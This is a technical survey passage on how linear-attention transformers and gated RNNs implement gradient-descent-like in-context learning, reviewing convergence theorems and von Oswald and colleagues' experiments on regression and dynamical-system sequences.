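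None of this shows that training arrives at the constructed weights. In the regression problems that von Oswald and colleagues studied, tokens have eleven entries, so a single layer with four square matrices has 484 weights, and the construction describes only a small family of possible settings. Training starts from random weights and the loss is not convex, so it could stop elsewhere or find a better algorithm than the one the designers had in mind. Ahn and colleagues started from this gap between what a network can express and what training finds. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise objected that it was unclear whether optimisation would ever find weights that match Akyürek and colleagues' construction. Their own construction is easier to check because it predicts the entries of two small matrices, $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, which can be compared directly with those of a trained layer.

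## Theorems on when training arrives at those weights

A proof that training finds the constructed weights must show that they minimise the training loss and that gradient descent reaches them from its starting point. In 2023, several groups proved results of both kinds for a single linear-attention layer. These results don't guarantee good predictions, because even the best weights for such a small network can leave large errors. The theory of deeper networks is much less complete.

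### The best weights for one layer

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assumed $d$-dimensional inputs $x_i$ from a standard normal distribution, a task vector $w$ from the same distribution for each sequence, and targets $y_i = w^\top x_i + \epsilon_i$ with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The loss is the expected squared error on one further input, $x_q$. They proved that any weights with the lowest possible loss make the layer output

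$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

for one particular learning rate $\eta$. This is the one-step construction with a zero start. Their formula for $\eta$ works out to $N/(N + d + 1 + \sigma^2)$.

The proof compares the layer with the ideal predictor, which for these data is the regularised least-squares solution $\hat w$ with penalty $\sigma^2$. Apart from a constant, the loss is the expected squared distance between $\hat w$ and the weight vector that the layer applies to $x_q$. The layer can't compute $\hat w$, which requires a matrix inverse. But the distribution of the data stays the same if one rotates all the inputs or flips the sign of all the targets. Mahankali and colleagues used these symmetries to show that replacing $\hat w$ with the one-step solution leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged everywhere. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant,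 and both are lowest when the layer takes exactly that step.

The best weights may still predict poorly. With ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions, least squares recovers $w$ exactly, but the optimal layer, with $\eta = 10/21$, has an expected squared error that is 52% of the error from always predicting zero.

Ahn and colleagues allowed inputs with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, without noise and with $w$ from a standard normal distribution. A preconditioned gradient step is then optimal. To see how the covariance enters, write $S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ for the covariance of the inputs in one context. A layer with preconditioner $A$ predicts $x_q^\top A S w$, so the ideal $A$ would be $S^{-1}$, but $A$ has to be the same for every context. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives $A\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \mathbb{E}[S]$, and for normal inputs the solution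 is

$$A = \Gamma^{-1}, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Sigma + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}\, I .$$

With long contexts, $A$ approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$, which corrects for differences in variance between input directions. With short contexts, the trace term acts as a regulariser. Suppose the inputs have just two directions, with variances 4 and 0.25. After training on contexts of 20 examples, the layer's average prediction contains 91% of the true contribution from the first direction but only 53% from the second. With 200 examples, these figures rise to 99% and 92%.

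The distribution of tasks matters too. When Mahankali and colleagues instead drew $w$ with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, the optimal preconditioner was an exact multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The shape of the target function matters less, since the optimum was still one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss when they replaced the linear targets with random nonlinear functions, such as deep networks with normally distributed weights in the first and last layers. They attribute this to the architecture, which gives the layer no way to use any further structure in the targets. This also limits what the linear theorems show about training, because a single layer of this kind can compute little that is useful besides a matrix times $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the training data mainly determine the matrix.

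### Whether gradient descent gets there

The training loss is not convex, even for one layer, because the key–query weights multiply the value weights. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that Ahn and colleagues characterised the optimal parameters without proving that training converges to them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved convergence for the same noiseless data in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many prompts.

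Zhang and colleagues start training with every weight at zero except one entry $u$ of the value–projection matrix and a block $U$ of the key–query matrix, both small and of matched size. They showed that the relevant zero blocks stay at zero throughout training, so only $u$ and $U$ change, and the prediction depends only on their product. From this start, gradient flow converges to the global optimum, $uU = \Gamma^{-1}$, and avoids the point where $u$ and $U$ are both zero, at which the gradient also vanishes. They left other random starting points to future work. The theorem helps to explain experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, which were less idealised because they trained with Adam, a common adaptive optimiser, on batches of new tasks.

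*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) finds that linear transformers learn directions in the data one after another, so the loss alternates between plateaus and sudden drops. The earlier equations of Zhang and colleagues suggest why. Early in training, the weight on a direction grows in proportion to the square of its variance, so the direction with variance 4 in the example starts 256 times as fast as the one with variance 0.25. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), gradient flow from a similarly aligned start only rescales features along fixed directions.

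The path of training also depends on the parameterisation and the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues merged the key and query matrices into one, and *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* cites evidence that keeping them separate can change the trajectory markedly. With merged matrices there are two families of fixed points, according to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), and the loss drops when the weights escape from the family near zero to the other. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that an idealised version of the Muon optimiser learns all the heads of a linear-attention layer at the same time.

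### What the trained layer can and cannot do

For a prompt of $M$ examples, the layer that Zhang and colleagues obtained predicts $x_q^\top \Gamma^{-1}\big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i y_i x_i\big)$. Ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and covariance, its error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most about $1/M + 1/N^2$, where $N$ is the prompt length in training. The $1/N^2$ term doesn't shrink as the new prompt gets longer, because $\Gamma$ still contains the correction for $N$ examples. In the example with two variances, a layer trained on 20 examples would still predict 53% of the weaker direction's contribution with a million examples in the prompt.

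Zhang and colleagues found that the layer handles many changes in the task. With long prompts in training and at test time, it comes close to the best linear fit whatever $w$ is, even when the targets are noisy or nonlinear. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples. But the layer fails if the distribution of the examples' inputs changes. Multiplying all inputs by $c$ multiplies its predictions by about $c^2$ relative to the correct ones, whereas least squares would still predict correctly. The layer therefore hasn't learned least squares, although the two give similar predictions on the training distribution.

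More varied training does not fix this. Zhang and colleagues drew a new diagonal covariance matrix for every prompt, with each variance drawn from an exponential distribution with mean one. Gradient flow again reached the global optimum, but with very long prompts the average prediction was only a third of the correct value, because no fixed matrix can invert a covariance that changes from prompt to prompt. A larger softmax Transformer with the GPT-2 architecture did better after such training, though it was still less accurate than least squares when the variances were nine times as large as in training.

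### Training on the next item

In next-token training, by contrast, the loss counts every position and the inputs come from the sequence itself. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that this training also produces a gradient-based optimiser in the forward pass. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, examined this hypothesis for sequences $x_{t+1} = W x_t$, with a new $W$ for each sequence. Their $W$ is diagonal with complex entries of absolute value one, so each step rotates every coordinate in the complex plane without changing its size. They gave the layer ready-made three-part tokens and started training with nonzero values only on the diagonals of the two blocks the construction uses.

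The outcome of training depends on the distribution of the first vector, $x_1$. Zheng and colleagues' sufficient condition requires that a product of up to four different coordinates of $x_1$ have expected value zero whenever one of them appears only to the first power. Some fourth- and sixth-order moments must also be finite. Independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite moments, such as normal ones, meet the condition. The gradients outside the two diagonals then stay at zero, and gradient flow converges to weights that implement one gradient step, starting from zero, on the least-squares loss over all transitions seen so far.

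Taking this step does not guarantee that the layer recovers $W$. For long sequences, the prediction for coordinate $j$ is the correct value times

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^6]}\; x_{1j}^2 .$$

The first factor is the step size learned in training, and the second is the coordinate's squared size, which stays constant within a sequence. Recovering $W$ requires their product to equal one for every nonzero coordinate, so all nonzero starting values must have essentially the same size. This holds if $x_1$ has a single nonzero entry, $c$ or $-c$, and Zheng and colleagues proved that the predictions then converge to the correct values. For normal starting values with variance $\sigma^2$, the first factor is $3\sigma^4/(15\sigma^6) = 1/(5\sigma^2)$, so the average prediction is a fifth of the correct value, however long the context.

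The 1/5 here and the 1/3 in Zhang and colleagues' example come from the same formula, $\mathbb{E}[\lambda]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]$, where $\lambda$ is the squared starting value in one case and the random variance in the other. In these sequences, the first vector sets the scale of everything after it, so a single step size must serve contexts of different scales, and the contexts with the largest scale dominate the squared error. In ordinary regression with a fixed covariance, by contrast, many independent inputs average out within each context.

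If $x_1$ is always the vector of ones, the first condition fails. Zheng and colleagues proved that training then does not end at plain gradient descent unless one zeroes the off-diagonal gradients. In their simulations, the blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which they interpret as a kind of preconditioning. When they ran the normal and single-entry cases from random starting weights, the diagonal structure still appeared, with different step sizes for different coordinates, and the test results matched the theory.

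### More than one layer

Ahn and colleagues restricted a two-layer network to symmetric preconditioners and let it change only the targets. They proved that, for standard normal inputs, two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate are globally optimal. For deeper stacks, they mostly identified critical points, where the gradient vanishes or becomes arbitrarily small. Some of these correspond to preconditioned gradient descent and others to a generalised form of GD++. A critical point need not be a minimum, but the loss at these points was close to zero in their three-layer experiments.

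Small changes to the setting can alter the optimum. *Context Collapse* considers two layers that share their weights, with two-dimensional inputs. The optimal preconditioner only rescales the gradient with up to 14 examples in context, but also rotates the gradient with 15 or more.

All of these stacks let the examples see each other. Under a causal mask, every position instead has its own weight vector. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out where a stack of layers with the constructed weights ends up as the number of layers grows. The updates stop only when each position fits its own example exactly, and the resulting weight vectors satisfy

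$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \frac{1}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}\,\big(y_{j+1} - w_j^\top x_{j+1}\big)\,x_{j+1} .$$

This is online gradient descent, with one step per example and a step size that does not shrink as examples accumulate. Each new example therefore gets a full correction, even if this worsens the fit to earlier ones. In the earlier three-pair example, such a pass happened to reach the least-squares weights. If the last two pairs, $(0,1) \to -1$ and $(1,1) \to 1$, are swapped, the pass ends at $(1.5,-1)$ and predicts 2 for the query $(2,1)$ instead of 3. Without the mask, the stack converges to the least-squares solution in either order.

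Ding and colleagues conclude that the causal stack may not reach the optimum even with unlimited examples, because online gradient descent generally needs a shrinking step size to converge. The problem is clearest when targets are noisy, because the last correction always fits the noise in the last example. In their noiseless test with 16-dimensional inputs of mean zero, the predictions approached the optimum, but the error took more than 100 examples to fall below 0.01. Convergence was even slower when the inputs had a nonzero mean.

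The theorem concerns constructed weights, and a trained network may find better ones. Ding and colleagues trained 24-layer softmax Transformers on linear regression. The mask raised the error from 0.0086 to 0.19 when all layers shared their weights, and from 0.0025 to 0.016 when each layer had its own. With the mask, the networks with separate weights had less than a tenth of the error of those with shared weights.

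### When the tasks change after training

Zhang and colleagues' finding that the layer still performs well on new tasks relies on unlimited training data and long prompts. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) dropped both assumptions. They drew a finite number of task vectors from a normal distribution with covariance $C_{\text{train}}$, fitted a simplified linear-attention layer to a finite set of contexts, and tested it on tasks with covariance $C_{\text{test}}$. They derived the exact test error in the limit where the dimension, the context length and the number of tasks grow in proportion, and the number of contexts grows with the square of the dimension.

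One part of the error depends on the test tasks only through their overall size. The second part depends on how well their directions match those of the training tasks, and it is large when the test tasks vary mostly in directions that were rare in training. Training on a larger number of distinct tasks usually reduces the error if the training and test distributions match, but can increase it if they don't. The second part also tracked the test error in a model outside the theory, a two-layer Transformer with softmax attention and MLPs. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.99, although a much simpler measure based on the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ reached 0.96.

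Training on the test distribution is not always best either. With few training tasks, Letey and colleagues got a lower error by concentrating those tasks on fewer directions than the test tasks used. The layer then learned the important directions well instead of learning all of them weakly. The advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew, and too much concentration increased the error.

### Gaussian inputs and the missing softmax

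The proofs use normal distributions for the moments in formulas such as the one for $\Gamma$, and use their symmetry to discard most of the weight matrices. Removing the softmax makes the prediction a polynomial in the weights, so the expected gradients have closed forms. Most of the theorems also assume tokens that already pair inputs with targets, so they don't cover how a network learns token binding.

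Some recent papers relax individual assumptions. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* addresses global convergence when attention keeps its softmax, and *In-context classification* (2026) studies linear attention that assigns classes through a softmax at the output. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) analyses a one-layer linear Transformer recalling tokens from its context, without assuming a particular data distribution. In this setting, gradient descent drives the loss to zero, and the trained model generalises to output tokens it has not seen. But many different weights are optimal for this task, so zero loss does not identify a single algorithm the way the regression theorems do.

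## Experiments on small attention networks trained on synthetic sequences

Most of the theorems in the previous section came after the experiments they explain. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues ran the two most influential sets of experiments. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* covers regression, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* covers next-item prediction. In both, they trained small networks on artificial data and compared them with a hand-written algorithm. Two networks can make the same predictions through different calculations, so matching outputs are evidence only about behaviour. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from the weights or from changes inside the network.

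### One trained layer and one gradient step

For the regression experiments, von Oswald and colleagues put ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs into each context. They drew every input entry uniformly between −1 and 1, drew a new weight vector from a standard normal distribution for every task, and added no noise. Each training step used 2,048 new tasks. They computed the loss only on the prediction for the query.

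As in Mahankali and colleagues' setting, the best single gradient step has about half the squared error of always predicting zero, while least squares has none. The gradient step's large error makes the comparison more informative, because all accurate algorithms agree but few algorithms make the same large errors.

The control was the same layer with the constructed weights, set to start gradient descent from zero with the learning rate that worked best on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 further tasks, von Oswald and colleagues compared the two layers' predictions and the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query input. Since the prediction is linear in the query, this derivative is the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted to the context. After training, the two layers' predictions, fitted weight vectors and losses agreed almost perfectly. The trained layer therefore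 behaves like a gradient step on tasks of the kind it was trained on, though von Oswald and colleagues point out that the underlying algorithms could still be different.

Von Oswald and colleagues next averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. Averaging can reveal differences between layers that have the same outputs, because a linear-attention layer multiplies its two matrix products, $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$. If each product were a single number, layers with the values (4, 1) and (1, 4) would compute the same function, since both multiply to 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies to 6.25. To correct for such differences in scale, they divided the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the trained $PW_V$ by the same number. They then averaged each product with its constructed counterpart, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the trained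 and constructed layers.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2022) studied straight paths between the weights of trained image classifiers. It found that if the loss rises along such a path, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture, the two networks rely on different features of the input. But a path without a rise does not prove that their mechanisms are the same. A single linear-attention layer can be checked more directly, because the two matrix products determine everything it does. After the scale correction, plots of these products show the pattern of the construction, with an identity block in one and a single learning-rate entry in the other. This is the best evidence in the linear-attention study that training found the constructed algorithm and not just an equivalent one.

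Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the trained layer outside its training conditions. They widened or narrowed the range of the inputs, multiplied the task's weight vector by a constant, or drew the inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, none of which were used in training. The trained layer, the gradient step and the average of the two had practically the same loss throughout. Unlike least squares, all three deteriorated quickly when the inputs were larger than in training, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones. Multiplying the weight vector is a weaker test, since the errors of any predictor that is linear in the targets grow in proportion to the constant.

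The other test applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. A step size that is best for a single step is too large to repeat, and both the trained layer and gradient descent soon diverged. When von Oswald and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps, along the same curve. With other multipliers, gradient descent was slightly more robust. The layer had therefore learned a reusable update, not just an answer that suits ten examples. This result was to be expected because the layer's weights nearly equal the constructed ones, but the test would have exposed small differences, which accumulate over many steps.

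The agreement also depended on the number of training tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 128 tasks, the layer did not resemble gradient descent, but with more than 2,048 tasks the match was almost perfect. Later work still varies this number. For example, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) treats it as one of three main parameters of a single linear-attention layer, along with context length and input dimension.

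### Deeper networks and GD++

With more than one layer, the trained networks beat plain gradient descent. The simplest, a two-layer network that applied the same weights twice, reached a lower loss than two gradient steps with a tuned learning rate. It closely matched two steps of GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step. The network's fitted weight vectors resembled those of plain gradient descent early in training and moved towards GD++ later. Averaging its trained weights with the constructed GD++ weights again left the loss unchanged. In a similar network that applied one layer three times, the extra diagonal entries that GD++ requires were visible in $PW_V$.

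The evidence is weaker for a network with five separate layers. Von Oswald and colleagues had to give GD++ its own learning rate and input transformation strength $\gamma$ at every step, ten numbers in total, to match the network almost perfectly. But by then the loss was close to zero, where any good regression algorithm would give similar predictions. The match was worse far from the training range. Averaging the weights also failed for most random starting points. This need not mean that the network had found a different algorithm, because a change of scale in one layer can be undone in another, and the simple correction does not account for this. They left a better correction to future work, so the evidence for this network is mainly behavioural.

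They found qualitatively similar results in a twelve-layer network with MLPs and four heads per layer, and in a network that repeated one layer ten times, although the repeated layer did worse than the five separate layers. Others have since found that training leads to different accelerated methods. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026), a single linear-attention layer computes the regression weights over several steps of a "chain of thought" and learns to use the heavy-ball method, which is gradient descent with momentum.

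### Standard components

Standard Transformers have softmax attention and layer normalisation, which rescales each token before it enters a layer. Both made the regression networks less like gradient descent. A single softmax head did not match the loss of one gradient step at any learning rate or starting scale that von Oswald and colleagues tried. A second head removed much of the difference, apparently because the two heads' trained key–query matrices had off-diagonal entries of nearly equal size and opposite sign, so their scaled sum was close to the diagonal matrix of the construction. Layer normalisation also raised the loss, probably because it discards information about the size of inputs and targets, but it made the network more robust to very large inputs.

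For nonlinear regression, von Oswald and colleagues used sine waves with ten points per task. In one network, they trained both the MLP and the attention layer. In the other, they fixed the attention layer to the gradient-descent construction and trained only the MLP. The two networks made almost the same predictions, both before and after the attention layer. This supports the view that the fully trained network learned features and then took a gradient step on them. However, both networks started from the same random weights, which makes similar features more likely.

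All of these networks received tokens that each contained an input and its target. In a last experiment, inputs and targets were alternating tokens, and a two-layer network had to pair them itself. It reached the loss of one gradient step rather than two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the neighbouring token but not on the others. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that the first layer copies each target next to its input and the second layer takes the gradient step. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax attention. They called these findings preliminary and returned to them in their work on next-item prediction.

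### Sequences from dynamical systems

A network trained on regression tasks receives a learning problem in every context and, perhaps unsurprisingly, learns to solve such problems. Language models, however, are trained only to predict the next item. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained networks on sequences without labelled examples to test whether a learning algorithm would still appear. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, they hypothesised that the network first constructs an internal learning objective from the sequence and then finds a solution by optimisation.

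The sequences came from systems with a hidden state $h_t$ and a visible observation $s_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = W f(h_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad s_t = C h_t + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $W$ was a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. There were three families of systems:

- In fully observed linear systems, $f$ and $C$ change nothing, so the network sees the whole state, and each observation is a linear function of the one before.
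- In partially observed linear systems, $C$ compresses a 15-dimensional state into five visible numbers.
- In nonlinear systems, the network sees the whole state, but $f$ is a small neural network.

A typical sequence had 50 observations. The loss was the squared error of next-item prediction, summed over all positions. Every sequence had its own $W$ (and $C$ in the partially observed case), so a network could not do well by memorising one system.

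The simplest network was a single linear-attention layer that received pre-built tokens, each containing the current and previous observations. After training, its loss matched that of one gradient step with an optimised learning rate and starting matrix $\Phi_0$ at every position in the sequence. The weights had the constructed pattern, with some fainter structure that von Oswald and colleagues attribute to a slightly different internal loss. Zheng and colleagues later proved convergence to a gradient step for a related family of sequences.

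A control experiment used the same $W$ in every sequence, so that only the starting state changed. The networks could now store $W$ in their slow weights, and seem to have done so: they predicted accurately from very early in the sequence and easily beat the optimisation algorithms. A single layer no longer behaved like a gradient step, and its weights had no clear structure. The optimiser appeared when $W$ changed from sequence to sequence but not when it was fixed, so the architecture does not impose it on every task. The main results were the same as before when $W$ varied but made the state shrink over time instead of preserving its length.

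### Token binding in the first layer

When each token contains only one observation, the constructions need an earlier layer to pair neighbouring observations, a step called token binding. Von Oswald and colleagues looked for token binding in standard seven-layer Transformers with softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalisation.

One method was the linear probe, a linear model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. From the first layer's output at position 50, a probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for observations further back. Attention weights and gradients can identify the route by which the earlier observation reaches the later position, which a probe cannot. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first layer's heads put nearly all their weight on the current or the previous token, whatever the data. Gradients showed that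 the first layer's output became sensitive to exactly these two tokens during training.

In partially observed systems, a single observation does not determine the next one. For example, suppose a point moves around a circle by the same angle $\theta$ at every step, and the network sees only its horizontal position. The same position can occur on the way left or on the way right. Two successive positions are enough, however, because

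$$s_{t+1} = 2\cos(\theta)\, s_t - s_{t-1}.$$

The rule is linear in the two positions, and the unknown coefficient can be estimated by least squares. The general argument is similar. Stack the last $k$ observations into one vector $z_t$. Without noise, $z_t = O_k h_{t-k+1}$, where $O_k$ consists of the matrices $C, CW, \dots, CW^{k-1}$ placed on top of each other. If $z_t$ has at least as many entries as the hidden state, one can normally recover the state from it, and then

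$$z_{t+1} = O_k W O_k^{\dagger}\, z_t,$$

where $O_k^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square. Predicting the next observation is thus again a linear regression problem, but with longer inputs. A 15-dimensional state with five visible numbers requires at least three observations.

The trained networks bound more tokens in this case. At position 50, probes of the first layer recovered observations 46 to 49 with low error. This is more than the minimum, but the extra observations help to average out noise. Binding was also clearer with larger tokens, which had room for more copies. For nonlinear systems, early MLP layers first developed features from which a probe could read the transformed state $f(h_t)$, and binding followed. These features make the remaining problem linear too.

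Binding neighbouring tokens is also the first stage of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that completes repeated patterns in text. Finding this binding in a network therefore does not show what the later layers do with the token pairs.

### Six linear layers and what probes find in them

To study the later layers separately, von Oswald and colleagues trained a six-layer linear-attention network on fully observed systems with ready-made tokens. Each token had 40 entries, and each layer had four heads. Each head had two $40 \times 40$ matrix products, which together contained 3,200 numbers. After training, these matrices consisted of ten-by-ten blocks that were close to multiples of the identity matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced each such block with the identity matrix multiplied by the mean of the block's diagonal. This left 16 numbers per head and reduced the total for the network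 from 76,800 to 384, while the loss stayed almost the same.

They also averaged the compressed weights with those from a second training run that began from the same starting weights, again with almost no loss. Because the two runs shared a starting point, this tests whether the compression kept what matters. It does not show that training always ends at the same solution, although they repeated the procedure from five different starting points.

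The 16-number summary shows that the network is not a collection of unrelated tricks, but it does not identify the algorithm. The data have no preferred direction, since rotating every observation gives an equally probable sequence. Any good algorithm for this task might therefore have blocks that are multiples of the identity, which treat all directions alike. Von Oswald and colleagues found the compressed formula hard to interpret as an optimiser and could not connect it exactly to their multi-layer construction, in which the early layers turn the query $s_t$ into the preconditioned query $\tilde s_t$ and the last layer takes one gradient step with it.

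They therefore trained two linear probes on the output of every layer, one to predict the next observation, $s_{t+1}$, and the other to predict a six-step approximation to $\tilde s_t$. Both kinds of probe were more accurate at later layers and with longer contexts. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that the network runs a hybrid algorithm in which each layer reduces the internal loss and also improves the conditioning of the problem, so that later steps reduce the loss faster.

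The probe for $\tilde s_t$ gives stronger evidence of optimisation than the probe for the next observation. The next observation should be easier to read from later layers in almost any network that arrives at a good prediction gradually, whether or not the network is optimising anything. The vector $\tilde s_t$ depends on the inverse of a matrix computed from the whole context, and there is no obvious reason to compute it except to solve a least-squares problem. The fixed-$W$ control supports this reading, since probes for $\tilde s_t$ did worse overall there and hardly improved with depth.

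But even an accurate probe shows only that information is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a network may contain information that its later computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers usually take linear probes to reveal features that the network uses, whereas a more complex probe may infer features that it doesn't. Using linear probes reduces that risk but does not settle whether the network uses $\tilde s_t$. Von Oswald and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would change $\tilde s_t$ inside the network and check whether the prediction changes as the construction implies.

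At every position in the sequence, a linear-attention network with $k$ layers had almost the same error as $k$ steps of the multi-layer construction. The construction was tuned to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the network, so the agreement does not result from fitting one curve to the other. However, the agreement is evidence only about behaviour, since another algorithm that converges at the same rate would produce the same curve. With six layers, the network came close to the exact regularised least-squares solution, computed by a specially designed mesa-layer, but did not quite reach it.

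### Replacing softmax attention with linear attention

The constructions assume linear attention, but standard Transformers use softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in trained networks. They recorded the inputs and outputs of one softmax layer, trained a linear-attention layer to reproduce the outputs, and replaced the original with it, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They did this for each layer separately, with observations of 4 to 60 dimensions.

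With high-dimensional observations, replacing any layer from the second onwards with the linear layer barely reduced the network's performance, whereas replacing the first layer reduced it much more. This fits the proposal that the first layer copies neighbouring items and later layers take gradient steps, because copying one particular neighbour requires the sharp selection that softmax provides, while the sums in a gradient step do not. The result also counts against explanations in which later layers use a sharp softmax to find the single best-matching past item, as an induction head does.

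Because this experiment intervenes in the network, it gives better evidence about mechanism than a comparison of error curves does. However, it replaces only one layer at a time, and it shows that the later layers work in a nearly linear range on these sequences, not that they descend a loss. The result may also have a more general explanation. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that, for in-context regression, training a softmax layer leads to nearly the same result as training a linear one if the prompts are long enough. Von Oswald and colleagues always made the context four times as long as the dimension of the observations, so their contexts grew from 16 to 240 tokens as the dimension rose. The longer contexts may explain part of the improvement.

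Repeating the probes and error curves on full Transformers gave similar results for all three families of systems. For partially observed systems, the construction matched the network's errors only when given a stack of past observations as features, and for nonlinear systems only when given the generator's own nonlinear transformation. This is what one would expect if the early layers supply such features and the later layers fit a linear model to them. The layers cannot correspond exactly to steps, however, because the comparison was between a seven-layer Transformer and seven steps of the construction, and the Transformer's first layer was used for token binding.

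### A few-shot test with false pairs

The last test gave the trained Transformers a task they had never seen. Von Oswald and colleagues took networks trained on fully observed linear systems and, without changing the weights, gave them ordinary regression examples in the form

$$x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n, y_n, \qquad y_i = W x_i .$$

The inputs $x_i$ were independent of each other, and $W$ was again a random orthogonal matrix. In the training sequences each item followed from the one before, but here only every other item did. After a brief initial rise, the error fell as the number of examples grew, so the networks could still use the examples.

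It did not fall as far as it could have because of token binding, in which the first layer pairs every token with the one before it. For three examples, this gives the correct pairs $x_1 \to y_1$, $x_2 \to y_2$ and $x_3 \to y_3$, but also $y_1 \to x_2$ and $y_2 \to x_3$, which are unrelated to the rule. With $n$ examples there are $n-1$ false pairs, and the next query adds one more.

The false pairs cause an error that more examples do not remove. In the least-squares formula, the fitted matrix is a sum of target–input products multiplied by the inverse of a sum of input–input products. As the examples accumulate, the false pairs' contributions to the first sum average out, because $y_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ are independent. But the false pairs add as much to the second sum as the correct pairs do, which doubles it. The solution therefore approaches $W/2$ instead of $W$. The predictions are then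 half as large as they should be, which leaves about a quarter of the squared error of always predicting zero.

With few examples, the false pairs have not yet averaged out and can make the prediction worse than it would be with no examples. In a one-dimensional case where the rule is to repeat the input, the network should predict −2 after the sequence 1, 1, −2. Fitting both the correct pair, 1 → 1, and the false pair, 1 → −2, by least squares gives a slope of −0.5 and a prediction of 1. The squared error is 9, compared with 4 for a prediction of zero.

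Von Oswald and colleagues checked this explanation by running ordinary least squares on the correct and false pairs together. Its error curve was similar to the Transformer's and also rose at first. This is again a comparison of behaviour, but it is more demanding than most because the hypothesis implies a specific, avoidable mistake, and the networks made it. It also provides some evidence, which the probes could not, that the later layers use the pairs formed in the first layer.

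Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the problem by separating the examples. They inserted the same extra token after every pair and trained only that token's vector on regression tasks, keeping the network's weights fixed. The error fell considerably. Adding twenty more trained vectors at the start of the sequence improved the predictions for the first few examples. The networks could also learn two regression tasks in a row, with a different $W$ for each, though nothing in their training had required this.

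Language models sometimes show the same early rise in error, which Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, call "early ascent" and explain differently. In their model, the training data contain several groups of tasks, and an ideal predictor first uses the examples to decide which group the prompt belongs to. A few unrepresentative examples can lead it to choose the wrong group and retrieve an unsuitable skill, and the error then rises until there are enough examples to learn the task itself. This can hardly be the cause in von Oswald and colleagues' networks, which were given systems from a single family and so had no separate groups to confuse. Both explanations could apply to language models, where von Oswald and colleagues present false pairs as only one possible cause.

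## Constructions and experiments in linear recurrent networks

Linear attention is a linear recurrence that inherits keys, values and queries from attention. Most recurrent networks have none of these. Whether they can still take a gradient step on their context depends largely on whether they can multiply signals together. Each term of the one-step prediction from zero initial weights, $y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$, is the product of a target, its input and the later query, so doubling every number in the prompt makes the prediction eight times as large. A recurrence with fixed coefficients outputs a weighted sum of past tokens, so its output only doubles. Many recurrent networks, however, contain gates, which multiply one signal by another.

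### Linear attention built from gates

Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, proved that such gates are enough. They studied a simplified version of modern linear RNNs,

$$h_t = \lambda \odot h_{t-1} + g^{\text{in}}(x_t), \qquad o_t = D\, g^{\text{out}}(h_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $D$ is a trained readout matrix. The state $h_t$ is a vector, and each of its units has its own fixed decay $\lambda$. Both gates have the form $g(x) = (W_m x) \odot (W_x x)$, with separate matrices for input and output.

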